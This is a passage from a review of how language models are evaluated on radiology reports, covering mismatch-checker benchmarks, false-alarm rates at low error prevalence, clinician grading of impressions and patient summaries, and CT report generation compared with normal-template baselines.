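A more recent study covers mismatches of every kind. Hartsock, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance*, ran a language model on 638 CT reports by 15 radiologists at a cancer centre. It flagged 80 reports (12.5%) for a mismatch between findings and impression or within one of them. Two other radiologists reviewed 45 reports, 41 of which the system had flagged for some kind of problem. They agreed that the model had correctly identified a mismatch in 27 reports and that five mismatch flags were false. They disagreed about three reports.

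If about four-fifths of the 80 flags were correct, about 10% of the reports had a real mismatch. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose up to three flagged reports per author instead of sampling at random, and the reviewers judged the model's flags instead of searching unaided. In one report, a reviewer noticed references to two different bowel operations that the model and the other reviewer had missed. Many of the mismatches were probably small, since the model rated about half of all its flagged reports as having only minor problems.

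### A benchmark of PET/CT reports

The largest test devoted to whether conclusions match findings is the PET/CT study by Warr and colleagues, published in August 2026. They collected 30,633 reports that 23 radiologists at Oxford had written for cancer patients over ten years. They kept 3,000 reports for testing and made faulty copies by changing only the conclusion. The originals and copies together made 11,500 test reports.

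For each of the five kinds of inserted error, the table shows how many a small specialist model and the best prompted model caught. The specialist has 15 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the prompted model, Llama 3.3, has 70 billion.

| Change to the conclusion | Test reports | Specialist | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conclusion replaced by one from another report | 3,000 | 97.6% | 96.0% |
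| Left and right swapped | 1,767 | 94.4% | 90.2% |
| Severity changed, such as "mildly" to "markedly" | 1,698 | 92.1% | 69.8% |
| Site changed, such as "upper" to "lower" | 1,523 | 91.3% | 73.0% |
| Disease swapped for no disease, or the reverse | 512 | 97.5% | 81.6% |
| None (share correctly passed) | 3,000 | 94.2% | 85.8% |

The main score, balanced accuracy, gives equal weight to catching errors and passing original reports. The specialist caught 94.6% of errors when each kind counts equally, so its balanced accuracy is:

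(94.6% + 94.2%) / 2 = 94.4%

Llama 3.3 scored 84.0%, and the other two prompted models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, did slightly worse. All three date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

The specialist model's advantage came from training. The model first learned to fill in missing words in about 25,000 Oxford reports, then to tell matching findings and conclusions from mismatched ones, and finally to detect the same kinds of inserted error as in the test. When the researchers trained Llama 3.3 on the same task, it also reached 94.4%, but it took more than four hours to check the test reports, while the specialist took about 30 seconds.

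Prompted models were also sensitive to small changes in the instructions. When the researchers listed "false" before "true" among the permitted answers, without changing any other words, Gemma 3's false-alarm rate rose from 16.3% to 71.1%. An evaluator who tries only one prompt could badly misjudge a model.

None of the five changes removes a single important finding from the conclusion, so the benchmark can't show whether a checker would notice that the radiologist forgot to include a lung nodule there. In 35% of the faulty reports, the conclusion comes from a different report, which is the type of error Llama 3.3 caught most reliably.

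#### Were the original reports consistent?

Because the study treated all 3,000 original reports as consistent, the specialist's flags on them, about 174 (5.8%), all counted as false alarms.

Some of these flags were probably correct. If 10% of the Oxford reports contained a mismatch, as the rough estimate from Hartsock and colleagues' study suggests, a perfect checker would have flagged 300 originals and appeared to have a 10% false-alarm rate. Oxford's radiologists may make fewer such mistakes, or the specialist may have learned to accept them because its training also treated original reports as consistent.

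Warr and colleagues found seven test reports that doctors had later corrected. Four named the wrong side of the body, two had typing errors and one was missing a negation. The best specialist model caught all four wrong-side errors but none of the other errors. Llama 3.3 caught three wrong-side errors and one typing error. Seven cases are too few for a reliable detection rate, but they disprove the assumption that every original was free of errors.

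A radiologist could check the 174 flagged originals in a few hours, and could also read a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many mismatches the model missed.

### Clues in the wording

Inserted errors can leave clues that let a model detect them without comparing the impression with the findings. In one example from Warr and colleagues' prompts, the conclusion contradicts itself. It says that a pancreatic tumour takes up the tracer mildly, then gives the tumour's "marked" uptake as a reason why the scan might miss other disease. That reason would make sense if the uptake were faint, not marked.

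Word frequencies can be another clue. If a program often changes "mildly" to "markedly", "markedly" becomes more common in faulty reports than in sound ones. The researchers tried to prevent this by also swapping words of similar strength, such as "intense" and "extreme", in sound training reports.

To test whether the models still relied on particular words, the researchers left some pairs of severity words out of the errors they inserted in the training data. Without the pair "mild" and "severe", the specialist model caught 71.7% of errors that used those words, down from 96.2%. Without "faint" and "intense", detection fell by only 1.5 percentage points. The model also became worse at catching severity errors with other words, so some of the larger drop came from having fewer training examples.

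The researchers also tried simple programs that compared keywords and word overlap between the sections. The best combination caught 59.9% of errors and raised false alarms on 23.4% of original reports, so crude word matching doesn't explain the specialist's results. But these programs used both sections. Training the same specialist on conclusions alone would be a better test of whether their wording reveals some of the answers. A score still well above 50% would indicate that it does.

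Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) found an example of this problem in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*. Their checkers had to decide whether a patient's report and a passage from a reference work both supported a statement about the patient's X-ray. A simple word-based program that never received the report ranked a supported example above an unsupported one 96.6% of the time, better than every untrained language model and every public checker in the study. The researchers therefore added pairs with the same statement and passage but different reports, on which a program without the report can score only 50%.

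### Four-way pairs

The test of RAD-LINTER, the checker in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (November 2026), removes such shortcuts more systematically. An image classifier gives a score for each of nine abnormalities, and a language model checks whether the report agrees with the scores. In an earlier version of the test, the researchers inserted errors into the reports, and a model that received only the report did well. They then left the reports unchanged and combined two reports with two sets of scores from other patients.

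| | High score for atelectasis | Low score for atelectasis |
|---|---|---|
| Report A: no atelectasis | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Report B: atelectasis present | Consistent | Inconsistent |

Each report appears once in a consistent pair and once in an inconsistent pair. A model that receives only the report has to give the same answer both times, so it is right exactly half the time. The same is true of a model that receives only the scores. The reports and scores also have to agree on the other eight abnormalities, so only atelectasis can make a pair inconsistent.

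On 131 groups of four pairs, RAD-LINTER classified 98.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program based on keywords and negations. It got all four pairs right in 94.4% of groups, versus 56.5% for the keyword program.

The design doesn't remove shortcuts that use both inputs. If a report mentions no abnormality and any score is high, the pair is probably inconsistent, whichever abnormality the score is for. A program given only such broad clues classified 75.6% of pairs correctly. In groups where report A mentioned some other abnormality, its accuracy fell to 56.3%, but RAD-LINTER still reached 98.3%.

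These results are about reports and image-classifier scores. RAD-LINTER doesn't compare findings with impressions, and its test joins the two sections into one text. No clinician checked the automatic answer key. Of the 131 groups, 99 concern an enlarged heart or atelectasis. The researchers also changed their training method after seeing an earlier version do poorly on the test.

The design would still work for findings and impressions. An evaluator could make a second version of the diverticulitis CT report with the kidney mass on the right in both sections. Combining each findings section with each impression would give two consistent reports and two inconsistent ones. Any odd wording from the edit would appear equally often in both kinds, so a model could no longer use it to tell them apart.

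### Real errors at two hospitals

Inserted errors are useful because the evaluator knows where they are, but finding out which mistakes radiologists actually make requires reading many ordinary reports. For *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two senior radiologists read 95,582 X-ray, CT and MRI reports from a hospital in China and found at least one error in 4,431 of them (4.6%). They then labelled 44,839 reports from a second Chinese hospital.

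They looked only for errors recognisable from the text: omissions in either section, contradictions between sections, wrong sides, wrong words, and technical slips such as writing centimetres instead of millimetres. Many of the wrong words and technical slips don't make the impression disagree with the findings, so the 4.6% isn't a mismatch rate.

Before settling on the final labels, the radiologists disagreed about whether there was an error in about 2.1% of the first hospital's reports (Cohen's kappa 0.783). That is nearly 2,000 reports, a large number compared with the 4,431 they finally classed as faulty. At the second hospital, kappa was 0.850.

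Wang and colleagues compared five language models on 10,000 of the reports and chose Qwen3 for the full test. On all reports from the first hospital, it caught 99% of those with an error, and 90% of its flags were correct, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, far below the rates in the PET/CT study. But Qwen3's accuracy was 96% in the comparison of models and 99% in the full test. The mix of scans can't explain the difference, since accuracy in the full test was nearly 99% or higher for every type of scan, so something else may have changed between the two runs.

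Mismatches between sections were the hardest for Qwen3 to judge.

| Real error | Share caught | Share of such labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Omission from either section | 96% | 83% |
| Contradiction between sections | 93% | 75% |
| Technical slip | 100% | 100% |

This is consistent with omissions being hard to tell from findings the radiologist was right to leave out, whereas a wrong unit is an error whatever the radiologist meant. In the PET/CT study, every conclusion was wrong by design, so nobody had to make that judgement.

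The researchers also gave 300 faulty reports to three radiologists with three to ten years of experience. Qwen3 put 96% of the errors in the correct category, compared with between 45% and 67% for the radiologists. The comparison probably exaggerates the model's advantage. A radiologist who noticed an error but chose a different category got no credit, and because every report had an error, the test couldn't measure false alarms. The radiologists also worked without the images they would normally use.

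### False alarms when errors are rare

In the PET/CT benchmark, 74% of the test reports had an inserted error. In a hospital, most reports are correct, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose 2% of reports have an error and a hospital checks 10,000 reports with the specialist PET/CT model. Of the 200 faulty reports, it would catch 94.7%, its detection rate across the whole benchmark, or about 189. It would also flag 5.8% of the 9,800 sound reports, or about 568. The share of flags that are false is:

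568 / (568 + 189) = 0.75

Three out of four of the model's flags would be false, compared with about 2% on the benchmark, because so many of the benchmark's reports were faulty.

| Checker | Errors caught out of 200 | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist PET/CT model | 189 | 568 | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 with its best prompt | 169 | 1,392 | 89% |
| Qwen3, at its rates in the two-hospital study | 198 | 52 | 21% |

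The specialist would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.9% for half of its flags to be correct, assuming it still caught as many errors.

The true share of false flags could be lower or higher than 75%. If 2% of the original PET/CT reports also contained errors and the model caught them at its usual rate, about 57 of its 174 apparent false alarms were correct flags. Its false-alarm rate would then be 4.0%, and 67% of flags would be false. But real errors may be harder to catch than inserted ones. If the model caught only four in seven, as it did with the errors that doctors had later corrected, 83% of flags would be false.

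A test on ordinary reports produced a similarly high share of false flags. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, ran o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 1,000 reports without inserted errors. With a single prompt, it flagged 12 reports with a real error and 179 without one, so 94% of its flags were false. The researchers then had a cheaper model remove everything except the findings and impression, and had o3 check each suspected error again in a separate step. This version flagged 14 reports with a real error and 74 without one, which lowered the share of false flags to 84%.

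The reviewers counted a flag as a false alarm if it marked a typing error or something they couldn't confirm without the images, so some of the false alarms may have been useful. They read only the flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors the models missed.

Many of the remaining false alarms came from treating acceptable differences as mistakes. In a sample of 30 false alarms from the final version, 16 were objections to wording that meant the same thing clinically, and 13 were supposed contradictions that the text didn't support. The single-prompt version had flagged a report for describing both an absence of pelvic masses and cancer in the pelvic bones, although the first statement was about the soft tissues.

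A radiologist who takes a minute to review each flag would need about 16 minutes for every faulty report found with the single prompt, and about six with the final version. An evaluator can calculate such figures only by running the checker on unaltered reports and having clinicians review the flags.

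## Grading impressions and summaries written from report text

To grade an impression against the findings, a grader first has to know what a good impression of them would contain.

### What makes a good impression

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) includes a prompt for writing impressions that also works as a list of grading criteria. The impression should answer the indication, summarise the most important findings, give the referring doctor a clear basis for deciding what to do next, and use only the report text. It should include normal findings only if they bear on the clinical question.

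The table shows how an impression of the diverticulitis CT from the first section could fail.

| Criterion | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Correct | "Perforated diverticulitis" |
| Complete on what matters | Mentions the kidney mass but not its growth |
| Concise | Has separate points for the liver cyst and the worn spine |
| Properly hedged | "Renal cell carcinoma", without "suspicious for" |
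| Answers the indication | "Inflamed sigmoid colon", without naming diverticulitis |

An impression can also hedge too much. "Possible diverticulitis" would be too weak for findings as typical as these.

The prompt also tells the model not to repeat measurements from the findings, though preferences on this vary locally. A urologist might want the impression to include the mass's growth from 1.4 to 2.1 cm. A grader should count a repeated measurement as a fault only if the model was told to leave it out.

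### Why resemblance to the original is weak evidence

Another radiologist could have written: "Uncomplicated sigmoid diverticulitis. Solid left renal lesion, enlarged from 1.4 to 2.1 cm, probably malignant. Urology review advised." This version meets all five criteria but contains only seven of the original impression's 23 words.

Changes in overlap scores are also hard to interpret. In *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation*, Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model on reports from the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) Medical Center and tested it there and at a second San Francisco hospital. The table gives the ROUGE-L overlap between the model's impressions and the radiologists'.

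| Type of scan | UCSF Medical Center | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| MRI | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Ultrasound | 0.51 | 0.25 |

The ultrasound impressions may have been much worse at the second hospital, or its radiologists may write differently. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations, and the clinicians in the study graded only reports from UCSF Medical Center.

Those clinicians could edit the impressions they graded. The overlap between the model's impressions and the edited versions was 0.84, far above the 0.47 for CT in the table, mainly because an editor starts from the model's text and leaves most of it alone. The two figures therefore aren't comparable. The radiologists also edited impressions that a colleague had written and signed, changing 5.7 words on average, so even a specialist's impression isn't exactly what another specialist would write.

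Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer*, found a more extreme case in Chinese ultrasound reports. Without an example to follow, Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen had a BLEU score of 0.000, yet clinicians rated its impressions 4.49 out of 5 for completeness and 4.00 for correctness. The model's impressions were long, while the radiologists' were very short. Clinicians marked the model down for this, giving it 1.38 for conciseness, but the BLEU score did not reflect that the content was mostly correct.

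### Three studies with clinician graders

*Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study here for comparing radiologists with the doctors who read their reports. It used CT reports from a cancer centre in Florida. For each report, readers compared the original impression with one from GPT-4.1 and one from a model trained on the same radiologists' past reports. The authors include staff of Rad AI, which makes the second model.

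| Study | Reports | Impressions graded | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio and colleagues | 60 chest CTs | 40 by the model, 20 by the original radiologist | Five chest radiologists |
| Hu and colleagues | 100 each of CT, PET-CT and ultrasound | By five commercial models, with no, one or three examples in the prompt | Two thoracic surgeons and one radiologist |
| Phadke and colleagues | 200 CTs of cancer patients | Three for every report | The four original radiologists, three other radiologists and three oncologists |

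In the UCSF study, the radiologists rated the model's impressions 3.56 out of 4 for clinical accuracy and their colleagues' 3.75. They changed about 12 words in each of the model's impressions, twice as many as in a colleague's. But the two sets of impressions came from different patients, so some of the gap could be because the model had harder cases.

The model's impression with the lowest accuracy rating named usual interstitial pneumonia, where readers preferred nonspecific interstitial pneumonia. These patterns of lung disease are treated differently. Serapio and colleagues note that assigning the pattern is subjective, and the readers had no images to check it.

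### Complete but too long

Models in these studies rarely lost many marks for leaving things out, and more often failed to select which findings to include. On the lung cancer CTs, Tongyi Qianwen, prompted without an example, scored 4.80 out of 5 for completeness but 1.41 for conciseness, and only 2.47 for whether its impression could replace the radiologist's. A model could score high on completeness by copying out all the findings, so a completeness score means little without a conciseness score.

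Adding one example report to the prompt fixed much of the wordiness. For CT impressions by Baidu's ERNIE Bot, the conciseness score rose from 2.46 to 4.49, while completeness fell only from 4.73 to 4.59. PET-CT impressions remained the hardest, and no model averaged above 2.99 on whether its impression could replace the radiologist's.

Two design choices affect these scores. Hu and colleagues defined completeness and correctness by comparison with the original impression, so an important finding that the radiologist had left out could not count as missing from a model's impression. They also removed explanations and other unrelated text from the models' output before the clinicians saw it, although doctors using the models would have had to read that text.

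A longer impression can also lack interpretation. In the UCSF study, the impression rated lowest for style repeated a lymph node's size and the image slice it appeared on, but left out whether the findings were nonspecific or raised concern for metastasis.

### Where radiologists and oncologists differed

Phadke and colleagues asked every reader to pick the best of the three impressions for each case. The shares below are derived from the differences they report.

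| Readers | Original | Trained model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| Other radiologists | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Oncologists | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

The radiologists clearly disliked GPT-4.1's impressions, which averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the originals and 34 for the trained model's. The radiologists who wrote the originals gave GPT-4.1's impressions 1.30 out of 3 for conciseness but rated them slightly more complete than their own. The oncologists had no clear favourite. They found GPT-4.1's impressions a little clearer than the originals (2.92 out of 3, compared with 2.79) but no more useful.

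Phadke and colleagues cite an earlier study of chest X-rays that found a similar split. Referring doctors rated GPT-4's impressions as more coherent and less harmful than those written by radiologists, while radiologists rated GPT-4's impressions worse on every measure.

Oncologists may still mind long impressions, because only the radiologists were asked to rate conciseness. That question may have made the radiologists more conscious of length when they chose a favourite. There were also only three oncologists, all judging cancer scans. A busy emergency doctor might prefer the 34-word version.

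The original radiologists' slight preference for their own impressions is weak evidence that those impressions were better. They were not told who had written each one, and at least six months had passed, but they may have recognised their own habits. The other radiologists chose the original and the trained model's version almost equally often.

All groups rated the risk of harm as very low. But ratings from a study of this size can't rule out a 1% rate of dangerous errors in a model's impressions, because a sample of 200 would include only about two.

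### How far the readers agreed

Agreement between raters in the Florida study depended heavily on the question. The researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha from 40 cases per group, each rated by two oncologists or by two of the other radiologists.

| Question | Readers | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | Other radiologists | 0.67 |
| Completeness | Other radiologists | 0.30 |
| Correctness | Other radiologists | 0.03 |
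| Preferred impression | Other radiologists | 0.03 |
| Preferred impression | Oncologists | 0.29 |
| Clarity | Oncologists | 0.05 |
| Clinical usefulness | Oncologists | −0.09 |

Agreement on conciseness was high largely because GPT-4.1's impressions were obviously longer than those of the other two models. The radiologists would probably agree less about two models that write at similar length. Agreement on correctness was low partly because nearly every impression got full marks, the same problem that lowers kappa when errors are rare. With a figure this low, the radiologists could still have agreed on most cases, but their ratings can't identify which impressions were wrong.

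Phadke and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to legitimate differences in judgement and taste. But they did not train the readers on the scales, because they wanted to capture everyday opinions, so some of the disagreement may come from readers understanding the same question differently. A practice round could have reduced this.

The UCSF study reported intraclass correlations of 0.67 for accuracy and 0.57 for style, but did not state whether they describe the reliability of a single reader's ratings or of the average across all five readers. If 0.67 is for the average, the reliability of one reader's accuracy ratings would be only about 0.29.

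In the lung cancer study, three clinicians scored whether a model's ultrasound impressions could replace the radiologist's, and their highest average scores were 2.97, 3.82 and 4.56 out of 5. They disagreed enough that one would have rejected the models and another accepted them. But all three tended to give higher scores when the prompt contained examples, so the study is better evidence that examples help than of whether the impressions were good enough.

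### Scoring only the diagnosis

An evaluator can avoid many subjective judgments by reducing each impression to a list of diagnoses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 4,293 reports from three Chinese hospitals in *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*. They used 15 disease categories plus "normal", and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the patient's full set of diagnoses. (This is a different team from the one that studied real report errors at two hospitals.)

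DeepSeek-R1, the best of ten open models, got 72.0% of patients right from the original findings. This rose to 87.1% when the researchers supplied the clinical history and had another model rewrite the findings in a standard layout. It rose to 97.6% when DeepSeek-R1 could give three possible diagnoses for each abnormality and any of the three could count as the correct answer. An impression that always lists three diseases would leave the referring doctor with more work.

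Six radiologists also diagnosed 500 cases from the written findings. They got 74.6% right without help and 90.6% right when they could see DeepSeek-R1's answer and reasoning. Seeing the model's output changed the diagnosis in 128 cases, 24 of them for the worse. Grading only the model's impressions would not have shown how often a wrong one misleads a radiologist.

This method can't test hedging because the researchers excluded patients without a definite diagnosis. They also excluded scans meant for comparison with an earlier one. The score doesn't depend on the order of the diagnoses or on any advice. To make the answer key, the researchers used surgery and laboratory results that the findings might not reveal.

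Models' MRI impressions fare worse in whole-report studies. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?* (2026), a blinded comparison of lumbar spine MRI reports, a board-certified radiologist gave the models' impressions a median score of 2 and the radiologists' impressions 4. The models' findings also scored lower, 2 against 3, so the weak impressions may partly reflect weak findings. The models in the Florida and brain MRI studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may understate what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

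### Patient summaries

A patient summary has to keep the meaning of the report while replacing nearly all of its vocabulary. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) pooled 38 studies with 12,922 simplified reports. Clinicians rated the simplified reports 4.45 out of 5 for accuracy on average. Average ratings were lower for suitability for release (3.93) and absence of potential harm (3.79), which only a few studies assessed.

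About 7.2% of the simplified reports contained errors. The rate of clinically significant errors was 0.9%, but that figure comes from only two studies. Patients and other lay readers rated their understanding at 2.16 out of 5 for original reports and 4.04 for simplified ones.

A patient could find a summary perfectly clear and still misunderstand the scan. In one of Paschali and colleagues' examples, a summary by Llama 3.3 placed blood clots in "the smaller airways" instead of the arteries of the lungs. Alabed and colleagues recommend testing comprehension with questions, which would also show whether the patient knows what happens next.

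#### When an addition is a fault

Graders of patient summaries have to decide how much a model may add. *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports* (Tasneem, van der Pol and colleagues, 2026) counted helpful information absent from the original impression as a strength, while Paschali and colleagues counted any new finding, description or recommendation as a hallucination.

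Graders find many errors under the second rule. Two radiology residents and GPT-5 checked 105 summaries by GPT-5-mini, and at least two of the three flagged a hallucination in 66 of them. Of the 100 hallucinations in those summaries, 45 were follow-up recommendations that the report did not support, and only two were invented diseases. A sensible compromise is to allow definitions of medical terms but count advice about the patient's care as an error unless the report supports it.

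#### Planted changes

Paschali and colleagues tested whether summaries reflect altered words in the impression, using 300 CT and MRI reports, six models and GPT-5 as the main automatic grader. The table gives the share of altered terms that the summaries did not reflect.

| Altered term | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Certainty | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Description, such as "substantial" | 21.2% | 23.6% |
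| Disease | 8.1% | 11.7% |

GPT-5-mini's summary did not reflect changes involving the word "suspicious" in 24 of 46 cases. This is a serious weakness, because in a report like the diverticulitis CT that word distinguishes a possible cancer from a proven one. However, some of these misses may be GPT-5's errors, because a change counted as missed whenever GPT-5 failed to list it.

The method is good at finding lost details because the evaluator knows what should have changed. Its error rates don't apply to ordinary reports, because some versions had up to 16 altered terms and a few swaps, such as "embolus" to "atelectasis", could produce impressions that no radiologist would write.

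#### What an F1 of 0.53 means

Paschali and colleagues checked GPT-5's grades against those of the two residents using macro F1, which averages the agreement on each possible grade (calculated as in the section on clinician grading). Overall macro F1 was 0.53 between the residents themselves, and 0.55 and 0.56 between GPT-5 and the two residents.

That score may not indicate moderate agreement, because random grading also produces a fairly high macro F1. Suppose two readers each flag 60% of summaries at random. They would both flag 36% and both leave 16% unflagged. Their agreement is then (2 × 0.36) / (0.60 + 0.60) = 0.60 on flagged summaries and (2 × 0.16) / (0.40 + 0.40) = 0.40 on unflagged ones, for an average of 0.50. The average is the same for any other percentage, as long as both readers use it. With three grades instead of two, random grading gives 0.33.

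| Question | Two residents | GPT-5 with each resident | Random grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the unchanged facts preserved? | 0.54 | 0.52 and 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Is the certainty preserved? | 0.50 | 0.54 and 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Is there a hallucination? | 0.46 | 0.52 and 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Does the summary reflect the change? (three grades) | 0.61 | 0.61 and 0.59 | 0.33 |

GPT-5 agreed with the residents about as well as they agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. On three of the four questions, the residents agreed barely more often than expected by chance. They agreed clearly better than chance only on whether the summary reflected the planted change, and for that question they had the list of altered words.

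Like kappa, macro F1 can be low when two readers agree on most summaries but one grade is rare. Paschali and colleagues avoided kappa because of this problem, but their measure only reduces it.

The hallucination rates are particularly uncertain. In the main test, GPT-5 flagged hallucinations in 30% of GPT-5-mini's summaries after word changes with the same short prompt, and in 18% after the researchers removed parts of the impression. In the sample that the residents read, 63% of summaries were flagged by at least two of the three graders. The residents probably applied a stricter standard than GPT-5, unless the sample was unusually bad.

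Tasneem and colleagues also found low agreement between raters. Two radiology fellows rated 500 summaries by five older models on five statements, including one about whether they would give the summary to a patient without supervision. Intraclass correlations for a single reader ranged from −0.17 to 0.36. The fellows' ratings fell on opposite sides of neutral in only 213 of 2,500 pairs, partly because one of them often chose the neutral option.

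The wording of the question also mattered. When asked to choose between accurate and inaccurate, the two fellows called 98% of GPT-4's summaries accurate on average, but both were comfortable releasing the summary unsupervised in only 18% of cases.

### Reports moved into a template

A restructured report is easier to grade than a summary because it should keep everything in the original. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues, 2026), the open model gpt-oss-120B sorted German free-text reports into templates. Five residents checked the output for 920 X-ray and CT reports against the originals and corrected it field by field. They left 88.7% of 24,638 fields unchanged and found unsupported content in 11 reports (1.2%).

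A radiologist classified the main error in the 50 X-ray reports and 50 CT reports that were least similar to their corrected versions.

| Main error | X-ray | CT |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete transcription | 31 | 32 |
| Wrong or misplaced transcription | 16 | 13 |
| Invented content | 1 | 3 |
| Unclassified | 2 | 2 |

Omission was the main error in 63 of these 100 reports and invention in four. Selecting reports by low similarity score probably exaggerates the difference, because the score falls a lot when a paragraph is missing but may hardly change when one word is wrong. A report with a single invented or reversed finding could easily fall outside the bottom 50.

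A gallbladder field that is empty or marked "not mentioned" looks the same whether the radiologist never mentioned the organ or the model dropped the sentence about it. Someone has to compare the template with the source to tell which happened. This weakens the argument by Puttkammer and colleagues that omissions are easier to manage than inventions because they leave such a field.

### What each design can detect

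| Design | What it detects well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the original | Departures from local length and wording | A wrong side or a lost "no" |
| Ratings | Poor selection and excessive length | The reason for a low score |
| Choosing a favourite | Which version readers would rather have | Whether any version is safe |
| Editing or correcting | The exact words a reader would change | Faults that a fluent draft hides from the reader |
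| Diagnosis labels | Wrong or missing diseases | Hedging, order and advice |
| Planted changes | Loss of a known detail | Kinds of error that nobody planted |

The strongest way to grade an impression is to check it against the findings and list the errors, and to get a separate judgement from the doctors who will use the report. Those doctors could write down a plan after reading only the impression, then note whether reading the full report changes the plan.

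## Grading CT and MRI reports written from images

A model that writes a CT or MRI report from the images must find abnormalities as well as describe them. The grader has more statements to check than in a chest X-ray report, and the reference report is more likely to be incomplete.

### Why CT and MRI reports are harder to grade

A chest X-ray examination usually has one or two images, while a stroke MRI shown in *PerFact* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 496 slices. The paper's report-writing model received three of them. Models that take in a whole CT usually shrink it first, and *TotalFM* (Yamamoto and Kikuchi, 2026) lists the sizes that several models use. Merlin, for example, reduces each slice from the normal 512 × 512 pixels to 224 × 224, so about five original pixels become one. A small nodule may disappear at that step. Leaving it out of the report is still an error, but improving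 the model's writing would not fix it, so evaluators should record what the model actually received.

An MRI also has several sequences, which show the same tissue at different levels of brightness. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) noticed that early versions of their brain model, Neuro-VL, described findings on sequences it had not been given. Such a statement can match the reference by luck, because the radiologist had the missing sequence.

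CT reports also contain more findings to get wrong than chest X-ray reports. In the datasets used in *RadMatch*, an empty report would miss 5.4 significant findings per abdominal CT, compared with 2.9 per chest X-ray in MIMIC-CXR and 0.6 in IU-Xray, both public collections. Many CT findings are incidental, meaning unrelated to the referring doctor's question, and radiologists differ in which of these they report. Findings missing from the reference report are therefore likely to be a bigger problem for CT than for chest X-rays.

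Many CT and MRI findings need a size, and models are poor at giving one. On abdominal CT, the model NV-Reason-CT found 1,852 abnormalities that had a size in the reference but gave the size of only 13. Another, nnFoundationViT, gave most of the sizes but got only 58% of them right. Zhao and colleagues asked Neuro-VL to measure brain tumours and found average errors of 7 to 9 mm, depending on the direction. The kidney mass in the diverticulitis CT from the first section grew by 7 mm in 14 months, so errors that large could hide its growth or make an unchanged mass appear to have grown.

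Comparisons with earlier scans need their own error categories. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (September 2026) separately counts false claims of stability, missed changes and changes reported in the wrong direction. The scheme is sensible, but the graders were eight copies of Claude Opus 5.5. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98, which mainly shows that copies of one model agree with each other.

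### The normal template as a baseline

Many models score no higher than a normal template, which is a fixed report stating that everything is normal, whatever the image shows. This is because the template misses every abnormality but contains no false ones. A model that reads scans usefully should score higher.

Take the diverticulitis CT again, and count only its two important abnormalities, the diverticulitis and the mass in the left kidney.

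| Candidate report | Missed or wrong | Unsupported | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal template | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Diverticulitis, plus an enlarged spleen and a gallbladder polyp that aren't there | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Diverticulitis, with the mass in the right kidney | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both correct, plus an enlarged spleen that isn't there | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second report found the diverticulitis and still did worse than the template. In general:

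errors = findings in the reference − findings the model got right + unsupported findings

The template's total is the number of findings in the reference. A model beats the template only if it reports more correct findings than invented ones.

RadMatch gave every patient in a dataset the same template report, built from normal reports in that dataset's training portion. For CT-RATE, a chest CT dataset, it used the normal report whose exact wording appeared most often in the largest group of similar reports. For abdominal scans, it combined the most common normal sentences and left out any that applied to only one sex.

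Scoring a template alongside the models also shows which scoring methods reward standard phrases. On CT-RATE, both ROUGE-L and GREEN ranked the template above all 11 models, while a score based only on the diseases mentioned in each report ranked it last.

The template is only a baseline for comparison and shouldn't be used as a report, because it would give a patient with cancer a normal result. Reports with the same number of errors can also differ in usefulness. On abdominal scans, nnFoundationViT made about as many errors as the template but recovered 24.5% of the significant findings, compared with the template's 1%. Whether that saves a radiologist time depends on how long it takes to find and delete the false claims, which an error count doesn't measure.

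### The RadMatch audit

In September 2026, the RadMatch researchers compared 13 CT models with these templates on four public datasets. Their automatic grader counted significant errors by comparing each report with the findings section of the original. Not every model ran on every dataset, so there were 41 runs.

| Dataset | Reports | Errors per report: template | Errors per report: best model | Highest share of significant findings recovered |
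|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin-CT (abdomen) | 5,125 | 5.34 | 5.38 | 25% |
| AMOS-MM (abdomen and pelvis) | 399 | 2.41 | 2.79 | 17% |
| CT-RATE (chest) | 1,549 | 2.11 | 1.67 | 38% |
| CTRG-Chest (chest) | 362 | 2.39 | 2.63 | 19% |

Of the 41 runs, 38 were statistically worse than the template. NV-Reason-CT and nnFoundationViT beat the template on CT-RATE, and nnFoundationViT was level with it on Merlin-CT.

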